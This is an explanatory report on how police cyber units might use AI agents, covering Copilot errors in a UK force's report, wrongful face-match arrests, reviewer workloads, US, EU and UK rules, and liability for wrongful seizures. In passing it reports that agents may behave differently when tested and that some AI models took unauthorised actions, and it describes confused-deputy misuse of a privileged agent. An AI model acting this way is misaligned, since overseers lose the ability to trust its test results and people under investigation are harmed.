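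In his letter *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, listed eight inaccuracies in the police report. One was the claim that Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river in Amsterdam. Dutch police told inspectors that one Maccabi fan had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown there by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke traced only the West Ham match to Copilot, but the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, cites confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query.

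The invented match can't have caused the ban, because it first appeared eight days after the group's decision. But a letter that police sent to the group on 10 October, six days before the decision, already contained some information from an AI search, according to the Home Affairs Committee. The police also had real intelligence about the risk of disorder, and some of the mistakes had nothing to do with AI. Guildford admitted that the number of Dutch officers in the report was a "professional assumption".

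Several people could have stopped the false claims. A senior commander wrote the report, the force's leadership apparently approved it and the safety group read it, but nobody checked the claims against their sources. Either club's list of past matches would have exposed the invented match. The force had an intelligence unit for validating such material, but Cooke found that some of the report never passed through it and that the commander responsible for intelligence wasn't involved. He also concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's case. The false claims fitted what officers already believed, much like the advice that the Dutch officers followed.

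In August 2026 the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, told Guildford, three officers and a staff member that it was investigating their conduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It hasn't yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer. Prinsley (2026) reported in *West Midlands Police scandal must not be repeated, warn Jewish leaders* that the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, released training on generative AI that same week, based on the principle "use. Check. Own".

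The case only partly applies to cyber units. Copilot answered a question, and people copied its answer into a report. The software around an investigative agent could require every claim to link to a stored record, and the claim about the West Ham match would have had none. But football results are public, and journalists and MPs were questioning the police account within six weeks. Outsiders can't check the dentists' server log, so a similar mistake in a cyber case could last much longer.

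### Wrongful arrests after a face match

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had suggested his old driving licence photo as a possible match for a blurry still from the shop's security camera. The search report carried a warning that the result was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest.

The police added a human check by showing a security contractor a line-up of six photos that included Williams's, and she picked him out. But she had not been in the shop and had only watched the same video. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

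Three years later, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking. Software had again suggested the suspect, and this time the victim himself picked her photo out of a line-up. Prosecutors dropped that case too.

A line-up is a weak check on a face match because the software has already searched for the person who looks most like the suspect. A witness who then sees that person's photo is likely to make the same mistake. Detroit police lacked evidence that didn't depend on appearance, such as Williams's phone location or proof that he had been in the shop. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people on a face match alone, or on a face match backed only by a line-up.

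The FBI also uses facial recognition, and its latest AI inventory includes new projects that generate leads from face matches, according to FedScoop. Cyber investigation is most like facial recognition when investigators attribute an attack by resemblance. If an agent searches thousands of past cases for the malware most like Harrow Valley's, an analyst comparing the two samples will probably agree that they are similar, but she would learn more about who was responsible from a payment record. Much cyber evidence is exact, though. A reviewer can check whether an internet address appears in a log, for example, and can settle many questions that a witness couldn't settle by looking at a face.

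### Ten reviewers and 2,000 findings

Suppose an agent produces 2,000 findings a day and a unit has ten reviewers. Each has six hours a day for checking and needs five minutes per finding. Together they can check 720 findings a day, or 36 per cent. The unit would need 28 reviewers to check them all.

Now suppose that 100 of the 2,000 findings are wrong, and that a five-minute check catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Suppose also that 200 findings could lead directly to action against somebody, such as a subpoena or an account freeze, and that ten of these are wrong. If the reviewers choose findings at random, they'll catch about 29 of the 100 mistakes and only three of the ten serious ones. The unit could respond in several ways:

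| Response | Mistakes caught | Mistakes that get through | Serious mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 720 at random | 29 | 71 | 7 |
| Have the agent report only 720 findings, including the 200 serious ones | 29 | 7 | 2 |
| Check the 200 serious findings and 520 others at random | 29 | 71 | 2 |
| Check all 2,000 for 108 seconds each | 30, if the short check catches 30 per cent | 70 | 7 |

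Reporting fewer findings would mean withholding 1,280 of them, about 1,216 of which are correct, even though this option looks best in the table. One of those might be the link between the hospital and the dentists. The unit would lose much less if the agent only merged duplicates. The agent could also withhold findings in which it has little confidence, but Mezzi and colleagues found that language models were overconfident when reading threat reports, so it might withhold the wrong ones.

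Lighter checks let a manager say that a person has reviewed everything, but a 108-second check beats random full checks only if it catches more than 29 per cent of mistakes. It might do so for a simple claim, such as that an address appears in a log, if the agent links to the right line, but it's far too short to test an attribution. Reviewers in a hurry may also leave mistakes that are tedious to fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a 2,784-person experiment in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

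Risk-based sampling is therefore the best starting point. It catches no more mistakes overall than random checking, but it catches eight of the ten serious ones instead of three. The 520 random checks are still necessary because they show how often the agent is wrong about findings that seemed unimportant. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as serious, since the dentists' complaint, for example, would have gone in the low-risk group.

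Reviewers can also reject correct findings, which the table does not count. Bono's analysts overruled 12 per cent of correct warnings. If reviewers rejected the correct findings they checked at the same rate, they would discard 82 a day while catching 29 incorrect ones. A unit should therefore let reviewers mark a finding as doubtful and pass it to a colleague instead of making them accept or delete it.

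### What makes review effective

Reviewers need the raw evidence as well as the agent's summary. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but help when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. An agent should therefore show the supporting log line and its time zone next to each claim. A paragraph about why the agent is confident would be less useful and might do harm.

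For serious findings, the analyst could read the log and write down her own answer before she sees the agent's. In experiments, this has reduced over-reliance. It may also make people stick with a wrong first answer, as some participants in *Confirmation bias* seem to have done. A second analyst should therefore settle any disagreement.

Either method takes time, which managers have to set aside. If the agent's output doubles to 4,000 findings, the same ten reviewers will either check 18 per cent of them or rush their checks. A unit can prevent this by letting the agent pass on for action only as many findings as staff can check properly.

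Reviewers must also be able to reject an agent's findings. In Birmingham, Cooke found that police had pressed their case so strongly that the safety group had "little or no option but to accept" it. A junior analyst may feel she has no choice either when a supervisor wants a warrant by the evening. She should be able to block a finding without her supervisor's consent. Only someone outside the investigation should be able to overrule her, and they should have to do so in writing.

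A unit can test whether reviewers are really checking by planting mistakes. It could use Bono's method, taking a real finding, changing its conclusion and attaching a plausible explanation. Suppose the unit plants five a day over a month of 20 working days, and its reviewers catch 80 of the 100. If they also correct 576 real mistakes that month, there were probably about 720 in the findings they checked, of which they missed 144. The tests would take 25 minutes of the reviewers' 60 hours each day. They would also give reviewers the feedback that participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed before they could tell a good adviser from a bad one.

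The planted mistakes have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overstate how well reviewers catch errors. The software must also tag and remove them before anyone acts on them, because a false finding about the student in Leeds could otherwise end up in his case file.

Finally, agencies should publish both how often reviewers correct the agent and what share of planted mistakes they catch, because the correction rate alone leaves out the mistakes reviewers miss. If reviewers correct 2 per cent of findings and catch 80 per cent of planted mistakes, the agent is probably wrong about 2.5 per cent of the time. If they catch only 25 per cent of planted mistakes, it is probably wrong about 8 per cent of the time. Publishing these two rates would not reveal the sensitive capabilities that the Australian Federal Police wants to protect.

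## Which rules apply, and who answers when an agent is wrong?

Reviewers will miss some of an agent's mistakes, so it matters what an agency must do before using an agent and who pays when the agent harms somebody. US federal agencies have detailed rules for risky AI, but in January 2026 the FBI hadn't yet met all of them for any of the nine high-impact tools it had disclosed. The European Union's written rules are stricter, but most of those for police don't apply until December 2027. If the FBI seized an innocent American company's server by mistake, the company would probably get the server back but no money.

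### What US agencies must do before they use risky AI

The federal rules are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21, 2025). AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. AI can be high-impact even with human oversight, so the FBI can't avoid the rules just by promising human review. The memorandum doesn't mention agents, but its definition of AI includes fully autonomous systems.

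Before and during any high-impact use, an agency must:

- Test the tool for the conditions it will meet in practice. An agency that can't see a vendor's code or model can send the tool queries and study its answers.
- Write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Somebody in the agency who didn't help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
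- Monitor the tool for harm and for changes in its performance.
- Train the people who operate it.
- Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
- Let users and the public comment on it, where appropriate.

The duty to offer an appeal doesn't fit criminal investigations well. The student in Leeds can't appeal against an agent's finding while police are keeping the investigation secret from him. The duty to test is more useful, but agencies could have to test repeatedly. Under the memorandum, an agency has to plan for a new assessment after any change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. The FBI designs its AI so that it can swap one model for another, and putting a new model in an existing agent could easily be such a change.

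An agency that hasn't met the requirements must safely stop using the tool, unless one of several exceptions applies. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if the officer judges that meeting it would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and the agency follows the rules where practicable.

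The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow its high-impact rules. This matters for the FBI because it is both a police force and, as DOJ OIG noted in its audit, part of the US intelligence community. By law, only the FBI's intelligence elements belong to that community. The bureau has listed nine law-enforcement tools as high-impact, so it evidently accepts that the rules cover some of its work. Cyber cases are harder to classify. An AI agent tracing the Harrow Valley ransomware for a prosecutor would be doing police work, but if it found that the group took orders from a foreign government, the FBI could argue that the agent's next search was intelligence work.

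### Would malware analysis or attribution count?

The Office of Management and Budget lists law-enforcement uses of AI that it presumes to be high-impact. The list includes identifying criminal suspects, applying digital forensic techniques and using "cyber intrusions", so it would cover much of what a police cyber unit does. But the presumption applies only if the AI's output is a principal basis for what the agency does next.

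Malware analysis could therefore be covered or not, depending on how investigators use the agent's output. If an agent extracts the control server's address and an investigator puts it straight into a warrant application, the output is plainly a principal basis for the seizure. If an analyst decodes the address again herself, the FBI could say that it relied on her work. That argument is reasonable if she starts from the malware itself, but weak if she only reads the agent's report and agrees, as many of the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial did. The stricter reading also fits the wording better, since a decision can have more than one principal basis.

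The list includes naming a suspect and enforcing sanctions, but not naming a hacking group. A finding that names a group could therefore become high-impact once the Treasury used it to freeze somebody's assets. Triage may be the easiest use to overlook. The Office of Management and Budget's discussion of risk includes AI that "silently declines to take an action", which describes what happened to the dentists' complaint, but an agency could claim that a low score isn't a decision.

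The table compares these tasks with the EU's AI Act. It is based on a plain reading of both texts, and an agency's lawyers might disagree with parts of it.

| Task | High-impact in the US? | High-risk in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking complaints | Arguable, if nobody reads low-ranked ones | Usually not, unless the tool assesses people's risk of becoming victims |
| Malware analysis | Presumed, if police act mainly on the result | Probably not |
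| Naming a hacking group | Unclear, but sanctions enforcement is listed | Probably not, unless the agent profiles its members |
| Naming a suspect | Presumed | Yes, if the agent profiles people or judges how reliable evidence is |
| Entering a server | Presumed | Police hacking has no entry of its own |

In the United States, the agency itself decides whether a use is high-impact. An official who decides that a listed use isn't high-impact must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, who shares the explanation with the Office of Management and Budget if asked. Some agencies reconsidered their labels around the deadline. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses in April 2026, which freed them from the requirements. Both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot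 assistant, so the new label may well have been right.

### The FBI and the deadline of 3 April

Agencies had a year to comply, until 3 April 2026. MeriTalk reported that in January the FBI had not completed the impact assessment for any of its nine deployed tools and was still working on fail-safes and continuous monitoring. Other parts of the department were in a similar position. FedScoop counted 114 high-impact uses across the department in *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, so the FBI accounted for a small share of the backlog.

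The Justice Department missed the deadline, according to FedScoop. In April it was one of five departments that had neither posted an updated inventory nor answered the news site's questions, and by August it still hadn't posted one. That is the latest public account of the FBI's position. By then the bureau had approved 139 uses of AI, and its chief AI officer expected some of them to be high-impact.

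The department may have finished some of the work without publishing it. In July, three months after the deadline, FBI official Todd Hemmen told an audience that the bureau was using AI for facial recognition. FedScoop noted that the inventory classifies the FBI's newer face-matching projects as high-impact. If he meant those tools, the public can't tell whether the FBI had completed the requirements, obtained waivers or kept using tools it should have switched off.

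Other agencies did report. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four more, and the Department of Labor said it had paused or dropped any uses that fell short. Police work is more sensitive than most of what these agencies do, which is a fair reason to publish less detail, but disclosing whether someone has signed an impact assessment would reveal little about operations. Lack of time is also a weak excuse. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

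The inventory also lists four Justice Department uses as agentic, up from none the year before. One is PATTERN, which estimates how likely a federal prisoner is to reoffend. The label is odd, because the department introduced PATTERN in 2019 as a points-based score. It may refer to new software built around the score, or it may be an error. Biometric Update's breakdown of the FBI's entries had no agentic category, so the four uses probably belong to other parts of the department.

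### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI according to its intended purpose. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk purposes, and five of them concern law enforcement:

- Assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime.
- Acting as a lie detector or similar tool.
- Evaluating how reliable evidence is.
- Assessing a person's risk of offending, or their personality or past criminal behaviour.
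- Profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime.

Lawmakers wrote this list with people in mind, but much cyber work concerns machines. An agent that unpacks ransomware probably falls outside the list because it evaluates a program. An agent that compares the Leeds student's sign-in times with a gang's working hours is profiling him, because it uses personal data to analyse his behaviour. If it then weighs the exchange's records against the provider's, it may also be evaluating evidence. One investigation could therefore move in and out of the high-risk category several times in an hour, so it would be sensible to treat the whole agent as high-risk.

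Police could instead rely on an exemption in Article 6. A tool for a listed purpose isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Converting every log to one time zone is a narrow procedural task. Searching forty sources and proposing a suspect is harder to justify as preparation, because it largely determines which suspects the officer considers, even though the officer makes the decision. The exemption never applies to a tool that profiles people, so it couldn't cover the comparison of the student's habits.

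A force that adapts a general product takes on more responsibility. If Dutch police buy an ordinary coding agent and use it to judge the reliability of evidence, they become the "provider" of a high-risk system under Article 25. They then have the duties of a manufacturer, including technical documentation and risk management, which few police forces have the staff to carry out.

Article 14 sets out human oversight in more detail than the American rules. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it safely. The force must choose people with the competence, training and authority to do this. A junior analyst who can't overrule her supervisor wouldn't meet this requirement, even if she read the agent's report carefully.

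None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect that July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The original Act also gave older systems used by public authorities until August 2030. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, including one on using only a person's profile to predict that they will commit a crime.

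Two exclusions matter for cyber units. The Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for national security, whoever uses it. If an intelligence service lends its AI agent to the police for a fraud case, the agent is no longer used only for national security, so the Act applies. The Act also exempts foreign authorities that use AI while cooperating with European police under an international agreement, if adequate safeguards protect people's rights. On those conditions, the FBI could send Dutch police an AI agent's analysis of the Harrow Valley control server without having to meet the Act's requirements for that agent.

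The EU's data-protection directive for police, in force since 2016, has more effect today. Under it, police may not rely on automation alone to make a decision that seriously affects a person, unless a law permits this and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. Police must also separate facts from personal assessments as far as possible, so an agent's report would have to distinguish "the provider named this customer" from "this customer is probably the intruder". Logs of who consulted personal data must make it possible to establish when and why. If an agent opened forty files, the log would need forty entries, each linked to an officer's purpose.

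### The United Kingdom and Australia

British controls focus on covert powers rather than software. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a chief constable can issue a warrant to hack a device, but a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must normally approve it first. The commissioner decides whether the hacking is necessary and proportionate. The Act has no separate test for the tool, so commissioners have to ask if they want to know whether an agent will choose its own commands.

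In 2023, Britain's police chiefs adopted a Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing, which covers AI in general. They committed to using AI lawfully and transparently, being able to explain it and remaining accountable for it. The covenant isn't law, and it made little difference in Birmingham, where the chief constable told MPs that his force didn't use AI, unaware that it did.

British data law came from the EU directive and has since become looser. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets police rely more often on decisions made by software alone, as long as people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene. Police can withhold those safeguards to protect an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable. The Act also ended the duty to log an officer's reason for looking at personal data. The government argued, correctly, that a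 dishonest officer would be unlikely to record an honest reason. But honest officers' reasons help auditors, who would find it harder to review an agent's forty searches without them.

Australian and New Zealand police agreed on shared AI principles in 2023, including human oversight and accountability, but these aren't law either. The Australian Federal Police has its own rule on human review. It is also bound by privacy rules, and in 2021 the Australian Information Commissioner found that it had broken them when officers tried out Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, without a privacy impact assessment. The officers had signed up for free trials, and an officer could start using a commercial AI agent just as easily.

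### What cyber-security agencies advise

The main official advice on agents is the joint guidance from the five countries' cyber-security agencies. CISA (2026), the US agency that protects civilian government networks, announced it on 1 May 2026. The FBI did not co-author it. The guidance is for organisations in general, and police forces are not legally required to follow it.

The agencies recommend limiting agents to low-risk tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data. They also warn of "confused deputy" attacks, in which someone with few permissions gets a more powerful agent to do what they couldn't do themselves. A constable who isn't allowed to search bank records, for example, could ask an agent that is allowed to. The log would look legitimate because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain with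 the example of a company's purchasing agent. Police software should therefore check both the officer's and the agent's permissions at every tool call. The agencies found that if permissions are checked only at start-up, an agent can end up acting on an out-of-date approval.

The agencies also concede that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. A police force can retrain or discipline an officer who exceeds a warrant, but it can only reconfigure an agent that does so, and the agencies warn that agents may behave differently when tested.

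The NCSC published a shorter summary of this guidance for British organisations. It warned that agents can act faster than people can review and that their choices may be hard to explain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. On 20 August it issued more urgent advice after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* says formal guidance will replace this interim advice. The NCSC wants organisations to ask how much autonomy a task needs, watch high-risk activity in real time and be able to halt an agent immediately. It also tells them not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards, SC Media UK reported.

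Good logs and a separate identity for each agent would help establish what happened when an agent makes a mistake, but they don't determine who is liable for it.

### Who answers for a wrongly seized server?

Suppose the Harrow Valley investigation leads to a second control server, this time in an American data centre. The ransomware group rented it until 3 May. On 6 May the data centre gave the machine and its internet address to Alder Lane, a small fictional freight company. The agent has a log showing the intruder at that address on 1 May, but it looks up the current customer instead of the customer on that date, so its report names Alder Lane. The FBI obtains a warrant and seizes the server on 20 May. The company can't dispatch its trucks for nine days and loses $300,000.

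**The officer.** The investigator swore that the facts in the warrant application were true. She had read the agent's report but not the data centre's rental history. Alder Lane could try to sue her for an unreasonable seizure, but would need to show much more than carelessness, such as a false statement made knowingly or recklessly. The Supreme Court has made such suits against federal officers almost impossible, most recently in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) and *Goldey v. Fields* (2025). A city police officer is easier to sue, but has qualified immunity unless she broke clearly established law. A judge's warrant usually protects her as well.

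**The supervisor** approved the agent for customer lookups and may have known that reviewers had five minutes for each finding. American law doesn't make him liable for his staff's mistakes, because the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) that each official answers only for his or her own misconduct. The FBI could discipline him, but Alder Lane would gain nothing from that.

The FBI had the agent's full log and knew whether it had finished the impact assessment. Even if the FBI hadn't finished it, Alder Lane couldn't sue over that failure, because the Office of Management and Budget specified that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. The company could ask a court to order the return of its server under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, and would probably succeed.

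Money is much harder to get. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but not over the detention of goods by law-enforcement officers. The Supreme Court read that exception broadly in *Ali v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2008). Since 2000, Congress has allowed some claims over property seized in order to confiscate it, so Alder Lane's case might depend on whether the FBI took the server as evidence or to confiscate it. The constitutional right to compensation for taken property probably wouldn't help either. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), an innocent drug wholesaler received no compensation after prosecutors held its medicines as evidence until they expired.

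The vendor that built the agent may have seen the same error in its own tests. Its contract is with the FBI, not Alder Lane, and American courts seldom award damages for purely financial losses when the parties had no prior relationship. A contractor can also share the government's legal protection if it followed the government's specifications. The FBI might recover something under its contract, but the purchase terms may cap the amount.

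**The model developer** knows most about how often its model confuses dates, but nothing about the case. It can say that the vendor chose the task and the FBI chose to rely on the answer. Europe's new product liability rules, which member states had to adopt by December 2026, treat software as a product, but only individuals can claim under them, so a freight company can't.

**The judge** saw a sworn statement that records linked Alder Lane to the server. The statement didn't mention the change of customer and may not have mentioned an agent. Judges have absolute immunity from damages for judicial decisions, so that fear of being sued by losing parties doesn't affect their rulings. She therefore can't be held liable for damages for signing a warrant based on a mistaken lookup.

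The mistake was simple and cost $300,000, but at every stage somebody can truthfully point to somebody else. The closest real case ended better for the company involved. In 1990 the Secret Service seized computers from Steve Jackson Games, a Texas publisher of role-playing games that wasn't a suspect. The company won about $50,000 in damages, mostly because a federal law protects publishers' unpublished work, which wouldn't help Alder Lane because it publishes nothing.

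Another case shows how a machine's error can become impossible to prove. In 2017 an FBI team raided the wrong house in Atlanta. The agent in charge blamed his satellite navigation device, which he later threw away, so the family couldn't check his explanation. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court sent the family's claim back to the appeals court without deciding whether the government must pay.

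An AI agent's log could be far better evidence than a lost navigation device, if the FBI keeps it and Alder Lane can get it. In August 2026 the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explained how agencies should decide whether an AI system's inputs, outputs and audit trails are federal records, which they can't simply delete. The guidance doesn't cover disclosure in lawsuits. The FBI could resist handing over the log by claiming that it would reveal investigative methods, or state secrets if a foreign government was involved. While the warrant application remains sealed, Alder Lane may not know that the FBI used an agent.

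The company would fare better under Dutch law. In the *Lavrijsen* case of 2001, the Dutch Supreme Court held that the state must compensate an innocent third party who suffers disproportionate damage from a lawful police search. The third party doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the United States wants faster seizures, a similar rule would spread the cost of mistakes among taxpayers instead of leaving it with innocent customers whose rented servers are seized. The FBI would also have to pay for each error, which would give it a reason to find out why the agent keeps making it.

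### Who can see what went wrong?

Lawsuits reach few mistakes, so much depends on official overseers. They look at different moments and see different records.

| Overseer | When it looks | What it can see | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Before a search or seizure | The sworn application | The agent's log and the leads it dropped |
| Inspector general | Months or years later | Internal records and staff, across many cases | Searches that left no record |
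| Legislature | When members take an interest | Testimony, reports and documents it obtains | Errors in individual cases |
| Independent commissioner | Before and after covert operations | Warrant applications and police records | AI used outside covert powers, such as triage |

Only a judge can stop the seizure of Alder Lane's server before it happens, but she hears from one side and may have just minutes to decide. She could ask whether an agent produced any of the facts and, if so, whether a person checked them against the original records. Adding this as a standard question on the application form would take little effort, and the investigator would have to answer it under oath.

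An inspector general is better placed to find a pattern. In 2026 the inspector general for US tax administration examined five high-impact AI tools that help the Internal Revenue Service choose its work. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments made under older rules, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Staff said they had checked data quality for all five, but only one had records of the checks. An outsider reading the agency's inventory could not have discovered that. A similar audit at the FBI would show whether its nine tools have assessments and whether anybody tested them.

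Inspectors general can recommend changes but can't order them. At the Justice Department, the attorney general can block an audit that would expose sensitive information about an investigation or national security, though Congress must be told of the decision.

Congress can order changes by passing a law or withholding money. FBI deputy director Christopher Raia told CBS News that the bureau had been transparent with Congress and oversight boards, and had sent at least 50,000 pages of documents for review in a year and a half. He didn't say how many concerned AI. Even if a congressional committee's few staff read them all, they might not learn how often an agent names the wrong customer, though a table of error rates would fit on one page.

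Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner combines several of these roles. Judicial commissioners approve warrants in advance, and inspectors later visit police forces and read their records. When the commissioner finds a serious error that significantly harmed someone, he must tell that person if doing so is in the public interest, and a special tribunal can award compensation. Some of the families whose homes police searched because of a wrong internet address learned the reason this way. The commissioner oversees covert powers, so he would mostly not review an agent that ranks complaints or reads openly seized phones.

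The United States has no equivalent for criminal investigations. Its Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board deals with counterterrorism, and it lost its quorum in January 2025 when the president removed three members. Alder Lane would receive a copy of the warrant and a receipt for its server, but no general rule requires the FBI to tell the company that an AI agent had looked up the wrong date.

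## Will an agent's findings stand up in court?

A court doesn't have to trust an AI agent to convict someone the agent found. If the agent leads investigators to a bank record, prosecutors can show the jury the record and leave the agent out. The agent's own conclusion, such as "this customer is probably the intruder", is much harder to use, because nobody can cross-examine software and a second run may produce a different answer. No court appears to have ruled yet on such a conclusion from an investigative agent.

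### Leads, warrants and trials

Police can use an agent's finding in three ways, and courts ask more of some than of others.

| Use | What the court asks | Example from Harrow Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Usually nothing, if officers prove the fact independently | The agent links an address to the dental practice, and the internet provider confirms it |
| Warrant application | Whether the sworn facts amount to probable cause | A sign-in from a suspect's home connection supports a search of the home |
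| Evidence at trial | Whether it is authentic and reliable enough for a jury to hear | An analyst explains how she decoded the control server's address |

Police can avoid many difficulties by using agents only for leads, as Bedfordshire Police do with Nectar, whose results they do not use directly in court. A warrant application needs more than a lead. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the US Supreme Court told judges weighing informants' tips to consider all the circumstances, including whether police had confirmed the details. American judges could treat an agent's finding similarly.

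Drug-sniffing dogs may be an even closer comparison. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a dog's success in training or certification can be enough to justify trusting its signal, though the defendant must be able to challenge the tests. The justices preferred controlled tests to field records because officers rarely learn about drugs a dog misses. By the same reasoning, an agent's results on closed cases would support a warrant better than a list of its successes.

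### How "only a lead" can decide a case

The face match for Robert Williams was supposed to be only a lead, but Detroit police used it to get a warrant for his arrest.

A mistaken lead can also turn up genuine evidence. Suppose the exchange account in the hospital case is in a false name, and the agent traces one sign-in to a student in Columbus, Ohio. An investigator obtains a warrant to search his flat based on that sign-in. She finds nothing from the hospital, but his laptop contains 4,000 stolen card numbers. Prosecutors charge him with fraud and don't need to mention the agent at trial. His lawyer later discovers that the agent misread a time zone and that the sign-in came from another customer.

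Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the student can get the card numbers excluded if he proves that the investigator included the false fact deliberately or recklessly, not just carelessly, and that the rest of her statement didn't justify the search. It is unclear whether swearing to an agent's finding without opening the log would count as reckless. The student would have a stronger argument if the FBI's tests had shown that the agent often misread time zones.

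A defendant can't challenge an AI agent's work if he doesn't know the agent was used. Investigators sometimes hide how a case began by rebuilding it from ordinary evidence, a practice called parallel construction. Reuters reported in 2013 that the US Drug Enforcement Administration trained its investigators to do this with tips from a secretive unit. The rebuilt evidence may be accurate, but the defence loses the chance to ask whether the original search was lawful.

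In England, officers applying for a search warrant must tell the court about anything that might reasonably undermine their application. But English judges exclude evidence mainly when it would make the trial unfair, and an unlawful search alone rarely does. So if the student lived in Leeds, a jury would probably hear about the card numbers.

### Why a second run may go differently

British police guidance on digital evidence, last revised in 2012, expects an independent expert to be able to repeat an examination and get the same result, but an agent may get a different result even when it repeats its own examination.

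Language models usually choose each word partly at random from the most likely options. Developers can switch this off, but the answers may still vary slightly because computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect the last digit. A typical program gets 0.6000000000000001 if it adds 0.1 and 0.2 before adding 0.3, but 0.6 if it adds 0.2 and 0.3 before adding 0.1. When two words are almost equally likely, a difference that small can change which one the model chooses, and the agent may then run a different search. If an agent had a 10 per cent chance of choosing differently in each of forty rounds, only about 1.5 per cent of second runs would match the first in every round.

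This matters less for findings that people can check directly. An expert can repeat the agent's recorded searches on the same copy of the hospital's logs, without using a language model, and should find the same lines. But repeating the searches can't reveal what the agent overlooked. To look for that, an expert might run the agent twenty times. If it names the student in fourteen runs and a former hospital technician in six, the student's lawyer will want to know why those six runs named the technician.

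A case may reach trial two years after the investigation, and the vendor may have changed or withdrawn the model by then. Police can keep a copy of a freely downloadable model, but they would need a contract that guarantees access to one that runs on the vendor's computers. The agent should also save every web page it relies on, because pages may change or disappear before the trial.

An agent can also alter the evidence. Opening a file on a running computer may change the recorded time of last access, and signing in to a server adds a line to its log. If the agent unpacks an archive, it may overwrite an existing file that has the same name as one in the archive. Investigators should therefore give the agent a copy to work on and keep the original out of its reach.

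### A record that another expert can check

For the Harrow Valley case, the FBI would need to keep at least the following:

| What to keep | What the defence's expert could check |
|---|---|
| Untouched copies of the disks and logs, with file fingerprints | Whether anyone altered the evidence |
| The model's exact version and settings | Whether a test uses the same model |
| The developer's rules and the analyst's instructions | Whether somebody steered the agent toward the student |
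| Every tool call and its full result, with the time and time zone | Whether the evidence supports each finding, and which leads the agent dropped |
| Versions of the disassembler and other tools | Whether a fault lay in a tool |
| Every human edit and approval | Whether a person strengthened a claim or rejected a warning |

Human edits are worth recording because they can be decisive. If an investigator changes the agent's "possibly the intruder" to "the intruder", the final report alone won't show the change. The agent's written reasoning is also worth keeping, although it doesn't reliably explain why the model chose a step.

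To protect the record, each new entry can include a digital fingerprint (hash) of the one before, so that changing round 12 would break the link to round 13. Somebody could still rewrite every later entry, so the FBI should lodge the latest hash with another body each day. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14), a qualified person can also use hashes to certify that a digital copy matches the original, which often avoids the need to call a witness to prove it at trial.

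A civil case shows why the instructions given to an AI tool matter. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes an engineer whom 3M hired as an expert after a fatal explosion in Houston. He asked ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault", and the other side obtained about 350 pages of his chats. The jury put 30 per cent of the fault on 3M.

In a federal civil case in Connecticut, a magistrate judge ordered the disclosure of an expert's AI prompts as part of her methodology. The order is on hold while a district judge reviews it. Criminal cases follow different disclosure rules, but an analyst who typed "find proof that the student did it" can expect hard questions in either kind of case.

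### What American courts ask of experts

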